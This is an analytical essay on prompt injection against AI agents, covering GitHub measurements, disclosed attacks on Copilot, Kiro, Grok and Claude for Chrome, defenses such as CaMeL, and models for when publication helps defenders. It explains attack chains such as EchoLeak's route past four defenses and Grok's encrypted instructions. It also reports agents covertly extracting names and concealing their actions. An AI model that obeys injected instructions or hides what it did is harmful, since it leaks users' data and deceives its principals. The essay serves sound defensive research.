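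Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text where one of the PDFs hides it. An advertisement also doesn't show that anyone has bought a tool or used it successfully. The email tool writes its instructions in white on a white background, which researchers had predicted criminals would do, but job applicants use the same trick. Criminals had also long used calendar invitations for ordinary phishing. The makers of these tools could therefore have thought of both methods without reading any research on prompt injection.

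### Attacks on coding agents

The most skilled attacks turned up on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Many projects there have agents that sort bug reports or review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text for those agents to read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives, in 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026.

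They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and eight tried to forge an agent's decision, for example by declaring that a bug report had already passed review. The other 16 tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task. Eleven of those came from one account and told agents to promote the account's projects before fixing a bug.

Over half of the attacks addressed an agent that the project itself ran. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration. In July 2026, for example, someone hid instructions in a bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, telling the project's own agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

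Researchers had already shown that they could steal credentials from Gemini CLI and other coding agents through text on GitHub. No other live attack in these studies is as similar to a published demonstration, but Nakibly and Babo don't connect the attack to the demonstration. The attacker could have worked from the project's public configuration or been a researcher. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because such a service can receive real secrets.

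Unlike Google, Nakibly and Babo saw no upward trend. They had every new public bug report and proposed change on GitHub from June to September, and they found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in those months. Eleven of the June attacks came from a single account, which leaves four from everyone else. GitHub's monthly volume grew by 55% over the same period. Both work at the security company Radware, and their finding is more believable because saying that attacks are rare doesn't help Radware sell protection.

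Nakibly and Babo also say that invisible characters, which are common in published demonstrations, play a negligible role in practice. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they looked for invisible characters only in READMEs, the introductory pages that a project's owners write. In bug reports, where most of the attacks were, they searched only for HTML comments, so they would have missed attacks that used invisible characters.

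Even an exact copy of published text doesn't prove that someone attempted an attack. Some of the READMEs contained a well-known jailbreak because a program that compiles lists of projects had imported it.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked once the software removed HTML comments. Projects can therefore block these attacks without seeing the payloads, though some would lose the hidden comments they use to coordinate their agents.

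### Why low uptake is hard to interpret

Attackers may make little use of published injections because publication gives them nothing they need, as the argument about counterfactual possession implies. On most websites that carry injections, the injections are crude, and whoever wrote them plainly didn't need a paper. But these are pranks, and the behavior of other attackers matters more.

Another possibility is that the attacks aren't profitable yet. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. A rough calculation also suggests that profits would be hard to make. A scammer who paid $150 a month for a tool and charged $3 per victim would need 50 payments a month to break even. If one in 100 agents visiting the page could spend money, and 15% of those paid, about the share of models that did so in Zscaler's test,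 the scammer would need about 33,000 agent visits a month.

If one in ten agents could spend money, about 3,300 visits would be enough. An attack that loses money today could become profitable just because people give their agents more power, and the published instructions for it would still be online. So low use now is poor evidence of how much total harm a paper will do. Some attacks may already be profitable, since a company's files can be worth far more than $3.

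The searches may also have missed the attacks. None of them covered private email, where a working injection could do some of the most damage. A malicious website can show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to an archive. Google, like Khodayari and colleagues, also searched for known phrases, a method that misses new wording and produces many false alarms. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of phrases on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false positives, often people discussing prompt injection.

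The newest pages in Google's comparison dated from February 2026 and those in Khodayari and colleagues' main search from October 2025, so attackers had had only months to adopt research from 2025. The GitHub study covers a longer and later period, and it searched for hidden text instead of particular phrases. It still found few attacks, which makes it less likely that attackers were copying researchers on a large scale on GitHub but doesn't rule this out for email.

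### What happened with ordinary software flaws

Researchers have better data on ordinary software. *Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, 2012) used records of when files appeared on 11 million computers to check whether malicious files exploiting known flaws had appeared before those flaws became public. It found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited that early. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

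Some attackers clearly had these exploits already, but far more attacks followed once the flaws were public. Publishing an attack may therefore still do harm even if a few criminals already know about it, because many more may learn of it.

The increase may not be the same size for prompt injection. Bilge and Dumitraș measured flaws that attackers had already exploited, so the increase may be larger than for a typical published flaw. They also couldn't observe what would have happened without disclosure. An injection that works on one agent often fails on another, while an exploit for ordinary software tends to work on every computer that lacks the patch, which suggests a smaller increase for injections. But that increase could last longer, because prompt injection has no complete patch, whereas a software patch ends the danger on each computer that installs it.

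Their method is also hard to repeat for prompt injection. Antivirus software can recognize a malicious file years later and look up when it first appeared. An attacker can reword an injection for every victim, so researchers would have to recognize the technique behind many different texts.

### Data that would settle the question

The companies that run email and browser agents are best placed to find out whether attackers use published research, because they can see attacks that never reach the public web. A company could record when each technique first appears in real traffic and compare that with the date of publication. If sightings rose after publication, attackers might have copied the paper or discovered the technique independently at about the same time.

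To separate these explanations, the company would need a comparison group of techniques that researchers had found but kept private. Suppose sightings of published techniques rise from 2 to 12 a month, while sightings of withheld ones rise from 2 to 5. The estimated effect of publication is then

(12 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 7 sightings a month.

The other three would probably have happened anyway. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported on wouldn't provide a fair comparison, because the attacks they withheld were much more dangerous than the ones they published. Organizers of a future contest could choose at random which of several similar techniques to publish first.

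Researchers could also put a harmless, distinctive phrase in each payload they publish. Finding the phrase in a real attack would be strong evidence of copying, although this method would miss attackers who reworded the payload. Investigators could buy the tools that Proofpoint found and compare their output with earlier papers. They could measure losses by watching scammers' cryptocurrency wallets for payments of the exact amount a site requests, then asking the payers whether an agent made the payment.

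## What happens after an attack on a real product is disclosed

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page and opened it next to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page. The instructions were to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing the user asked about the weather, the assistant made small talk, found out that the user was a journalist, got a name, and offered a link with a scrambled version of the name in its address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to an attacker.

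The team also got Bing Chat to promote a fake gift card, summarize search results wrongly and avoid The New York Times as a source. They influenced the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, by planting instructions in code comments, although this worked much less well inside larger programs. They tested their most alarming attack, an email that makes an assistant forward it to the user's contacts, only on a mock assistant they had built with GPT-4. They showed that such attacks were possible but gave no success rates. Many of the attacks worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed.

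Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks, then published all their prompts. They mention no reply or fix in their account of the disclosure. They justified publication by citing a decade of research on attacks against machine learning, which suggested that a clear-cut defense would be hard to find. Waiting for one could have delayed publication indefinitely while millions more people started using these assistants. They kept their injections off public websites to avoid harming anyone.

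The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's work email and files. Other researchers later found ways to steal data through it in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### Five reports and their outcomes

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot, needed only one email and no click by the victim. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the security firm Aim Security disclosed it to Microsoft in January. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but The Decoder says that new problems appeared in May and that Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had dealt with them. A year later another firm, Varonis, published SearchLeak, which could steal emails and files from Copilot's search feature after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft had fixed this flaw on its own servers before publication.

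Amazon's Kiro is a programming tool with a built-in agent. AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, describes how an attacker could put instructions in a folder's name to make the agent send private files to a website. The victim had to open the attacker's project in a particular way and send the agent a message, but any message would do. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* dates the report to December 11, 2025. Amazon says it fixed the flaw in its January 15 update, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026).

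The attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, starts when a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains encrypted text and directions for decrypting it. Filters can't read the encrypted text, but Grok can decrypt it by running code, and then trusts the result because its own code produced it. The decrypted instructions make Grok open a web address that contains the user's name, rough location and prompts from the conversation. The security firm Adversa AI, which describes the attack in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), says xAI acknowledged its report but didn't answer two later messages.

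A July 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, uses an ordinary software flaw rather than prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check that the click is real. Another browser extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, without planting any text to fool the model.

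The identifiers in the table are mostly CVE numbers, which refer to entries in the standard public catalog of software flaws.

| Product | Reported | Published | Vendor's response | Identifier | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | June 11, 2025 | First fix in April, final fix in May | CVE-2025-32711 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Amazon Kiro | December 11, 2025 | August 27, 2026 | Fix on January 15 | AVID-2026-R0418, no CVE | None reported |
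| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | By June 4, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | Fix in early June | CVE-2026-42824 | None reported |
| Claude for Chrome | May 21, 2026 | July 2026 | Closed the reports as resolved, but the flaw remained eight versions later | None reported | None reported |
| Grok | June 3, 2026 | August 20, 2026 | Acknowledgment only; the attack still worked on August 19 | None reported | None reported |

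Publishing the first three attacks probably did little direct harm, because the fixes came first. Amazon's users had more than seven months to update. Publication therefore can't have caused those fixes, although the expectation of it may have hurried the vendors. Private reporting had produced no fix for Grok after eleven weeks. In Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a researcher who had reported several earlier injection flaws to xAI says the company closed all of them as "Informational".

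Programmers know how to check whether a click is real, so the difficulty of prompt injection doesn't explain the delay over Claude for Chrome. In May, Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw by limiting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), this changed what could be asked, "but not who could ask it". Anthropic may have considered the remaining risk small, because the victim must already have a malicious extension installed and, by default, must approve the task.

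Vendors can also respond very differently to the same attack. In July 2026, LayerX published an attack that used a game scenario to get six browser agents to hand over passwords. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller vendors didn't respond. Researchers planning a disclosure therefore can't assume that every affected vendor will fix the flaw.

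The last column of the table is weak evidence that nobody used these attacks. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak, a similar 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the theft might therefore leave no trace in the victim's browser or the employer's monitoring. Only the vendor could look for past thefts, so outsiders have to rely on what it reports.

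### Closing a route without fixing the weakness

EchoLeak got past four defenses. Microsoft had a detector for injections, so the attacker wrote the email as though it were addressed to a human colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognized only one of the two common ways of writing a link. A link would still have needed a click, so the attacker used an image, which the software loads automatically. Finally, Copilot could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, and it passed the stolen data to the attacker.

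Microsoft was right to close each of these gaps. If software never loads outside images, an attacker can't steal data through one, however persuasive the email. But the model would still follow instructions from a stranger's email, and the next attacker needs only one route that is still open. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that the 2024 attack on Copilot used a clickable link containing invisible data, and that Microsoft took from February to July to fix it. That fix didn't prevent EchoLeak, and the fix for EchoLeak didn't prevent SearchLeak.

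Kiro has a similar history. A researcher reported in July 2025 that injected instructions could make its agent run an attacker's commands. Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro* recommends that the agent stop writing files without approval and that Amazon move sensitive settings out of the project folder. Amazon fixed that flaw within three weeks. In the attack reported in December, the agent again wrote to Kiro's settings, this time to send data out. In June 2026 Amazon fixed another flaw, which let crafted instructions write to files that Kiro runs automatically. AWS (2026) attributes this flaw to insufficient restrictions on the agent's file-writing tool. A broad restriction in 2025 on what the agent could write might have prevented all three attacks, but it would have made the agent less convenient to use.

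*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, a press report, compares such fixes to putting a guardrail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The comparison slightly understates their value, since guardrails save lives. Researchers should still say which kind of fix a vendor has made, because customers may otherwise assume that a patched agent no longer follows instructions from strangers.

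### Bounties without public warnings

The security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University hijacked three coding agents by planting instructions in text on GitHub. One was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes to software for flaws. The instructions made it reveal the passwords and access keys it was running with.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid $100 and Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds that Google paid $1,337. According to The Next Web, none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic, which had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, did add to the security notes in its documentation, but few customers reread documentation to check for newly discovered critical flaws.

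The fixes were narrow too. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one command and Google had added warnings to its agent's instructions, but that both agents still had more power than they needed. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with a different payload, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass.

Customers are worse off when a vendor pays for a report of a flaw but doesn't disclose the flaw. Many companies stay on an older version of a tool so that an update won't break anything, and they use scanning software to warn them when that version has a known flaw. The scanners look for CVE numbers, so they miss a flaw that has none. A company that doesn't know its keys were exposed also has no reason to replace them or check whether anyone used them. Buyers can't consider undisclosed flaws when they choose between products, and makers of similar agents don't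 learn that they should check their own products for the same flaw.

An advisory matters most for software that customers install themselves. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone on its own servers, but Kiro's users had to install an update. Amazon's practice has varied. It issued no CVE number for the July 2025 flaw in Kiro, but AWS (2025) listed affected versions of Kiro and another agent, Amazon Q Developer, and thanked the researchers. That bulletin lists Kiro 0.1.42 as affected, while Embrace the Red lists it as the fixed version. They may be describing different flaws, but a user of version 0.1.42 couldn't easily tell. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* states that the person who reported a flaw in that agent couldn't work out which version fixed it.

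Vendors sometimes give these flaws public identifiers, called CVE numbers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that began with a single GitHub bug report. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists two CVE numbers for the research. In one of the attacks, Claude Code leaked data through an address on its approved list, much as Copilot had with EchoLeak. Public write-ups let vendors learn from each other's mistakes, though that evidently did not happen widely enough to prevent this attack.

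### Separating the plan from the data

A vendor can rely less on closing attack routes by changing how the agent is built. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which turns a user's request into a program before reading any outside data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to the company's accountant. CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program to find the latest invoice, extract its total, look up the accountant's address, and send the total there. The second model reads the invoice but has no tools and can only return the value the program requests. If the invoice contains an instruction to send the company's files to a stranger, this may affect the second model's output, but that model can't send anything or add a step to the program.

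The attacker could still try to corrupt a value, so the software that runs the program records where each value came from and applies rules before each tool call. One rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an outside document. Rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker, because neither model has to recognize an attack for this protection to work.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. That loss is modest for an agent that handles payments, but AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL, and an agent with CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn.

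CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible, such as an invoice that states a false total or a malicious web page that produces a misleading summary. Somebody has to write its rules, and if they are too strict, the agent will ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. The rules must also cover every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, data left when Copilot's answer appeared on the screen, without the agent calling a tool to send it. CaMeL would reliably stop such a leak only if its rules treated displaying an image from an outside address as sending data there.

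Vendors can adopt only parts of the design. Adversa recommends that agents process outside content in a separate context that has no tools or passwords and returns only structured data. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, which makes Copilot less useful but removes the attacker's entry point. Reddy and Gujral's first suggestion, putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey it, is much weaker because text that imitates a user easily overrides such tags.

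### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

The best evidence that publication leads vendors to release patches sooner comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw became public, its vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch in any given week. For example, a vendor with a 4% chance of releasing the patch each week before disclosure would have a 10% chance afterward, and the average wait would fall from 25 weeks to 10.

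That is a large effect, but it doesn't justify publishing immediately. In the timing model from the case for restraint, publication adds M attackers to the N who already know about a flaw, and it brings the fix forward from week T to week t. It reduces harm if N(T − t) > M·t. If T is 2.5 times t, this becomes

1.5·N·t > M·t, or M < 1.5·N.

A faster patch makes up for immediate publication only if fewer than three new attackers start using the attack for every two who already knew about it. A payload that anyone can paste into an email could easily attract more than that. Telling the vendor privately and setting a deadline may create much of the same pressure to patch without informing more attackers.

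Arora and colleagues' result may not apply to prompt injection. They measured the time until a patch, but a vendor under pressure over an injection can quickly block one phrase. That would appear in the data as a fast fix and achieve very little.

People can also easily credit disclosure with improvements it didn't cause. Adversa used its encryption trick to jailbreak Google's Gemini as well, but didn't report this to Google, whose disclosure program excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate against Gemini still fell sharply between June and August. If Adversa had reported it in June, the improvement would have looked like a response to the report.

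### Choosing what to release

Researchers can release part of their work, release it later or release it to fewer people. Each choice helps a different group.

| Release | Defenders who gain most | What attackers gain | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result only | Users and companies deciding what an agent may access | Little more than a hint about where to look | The flaw is still open, and users can protect themselves |
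| The method | Developers of similar agents, designers of defenses | Skilled attackers can rebuild the attack | Many products share the weakness, and their developers can act on it |
| Code that generates attacks | Designers testing new defenses, small companies | Anyone with some technical skill can aim it at a new target | The target is a research defense, or vendors have had time to prepare |
| Working payloads | Testers checking for known attacks | Anyone can copy them | They no longer work on products in use |
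| Full details after a delay | The vendor at first, then everyone | Little, if users have installed the fix | The vendor is responsive and a real fix is possible |
| Full details for vetted testers | Vendors, government institutes and evaluators | Only what leaks | The attack works on many products and has no good fix |

A researcher can combine these choices. Adversa published the result and the method but withheld the payloads. It also posted a partly blacked-out video of the theft, which showed readers that the attack worked without giving them anything to copy. However, outsiders can't repeat the test from a video. If a vendor disputes the result, a trusted evaluator should get the payload so that someone other than the discoverer can settle the matter.

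Giving full details only to vetted testers leaves out most small companies. Publishing the general method while restricting the payloads would help them, if the method isn't easy to turn into an attack.

### When publication favors defenders

The timing model assumes that a fix ends the danger, which prompt injection fixes rarely do. Suppose instead that publication leads defenders to cut each attacker's success by a share r after t weeks, and that the attack would otherwise stay useful for H weeks. If nobody publishes and nothing changes, the harm is N·H. If somebody publishes, all N + M attackers work at full strength for t weeks and at a reduced rate for the rest:

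(N + M)·[t + (1 − r)(H − t)].

This is less than N·H when

r·(1 − t/H) > M/(N + M).

The left side is the share of harm per attacker that the response prevents over the whole period. The right side is the share of attackers who learned of the attack from the publication. Publication therefore favors defenders when it leads to a strong defense early in the attack's useful life and most capable attackers already knew of the attack. If a private report would have brought the same defense just as soon, publishing before the fix only adds attackers. This was true of EchoLeak in early 2025, so Aim was right to wait.

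In the Grok case, a private report had already failed. Suppose the attack would stay useful for a year, and the publicity made xAI block 90% of attempts within four weeks. The left side is then 0.9 × (1 − 4/52), or about 0.83, so publication reduces harm even if it brings in nearly five new attackers for each existing one. If xAI took half a year and blocked only half of the attempts, the left side would fall to 0.25, and publication would do more harm than good if it brought in more than one new attacker for every three existing ones.

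Nobody outside xAI could have known in August which of these was closer, and xAI's record gave little reason for optimism. It was therefore important to keep M small, and withholding the payloads helped. Adversa still explained the trick in enough detail for a competent programmer to reconstruct much of it. The detail was useful to people who build coding agents, which also run code and often hold far more valuable passwords. Grok's users needed only the result, since they could protect themselves by not asking it to summarize unfamiliar pages in conversations containing private information. The formula leaves out this benefit, which doesn't depend on xAI doing anything. On balance, Adversa's decision to publish seems justified, though the case would be weaker if the description proved nearly as easy to use as a payload.

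The balance was much better when Yin and colleagues released PISmith, their program for training an attacker. It succeeded in 94.0% of cases against the academic defense MetaSecAlign, but a newly trained version succeeded in only 9.0% against the later SecOPD, a relative drop of about 90%. Even if such a response took half of the attack's useful life, the left side would be 0.45, so publication would help as long as new attackers made up less than 45% of the total.

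The stakes were also lower, because an attacker gains nothing by breaking a defense that protects no real inbox. The main danger was that somebody would use PISmith against a commercial agent, though it did poorly against frontier models without further work. Defenders also needed the code. SecOPD's designers could not have trained a new attacker from a reported success rate, and old payloads would have tested their defense only against attacks written for other defenses.
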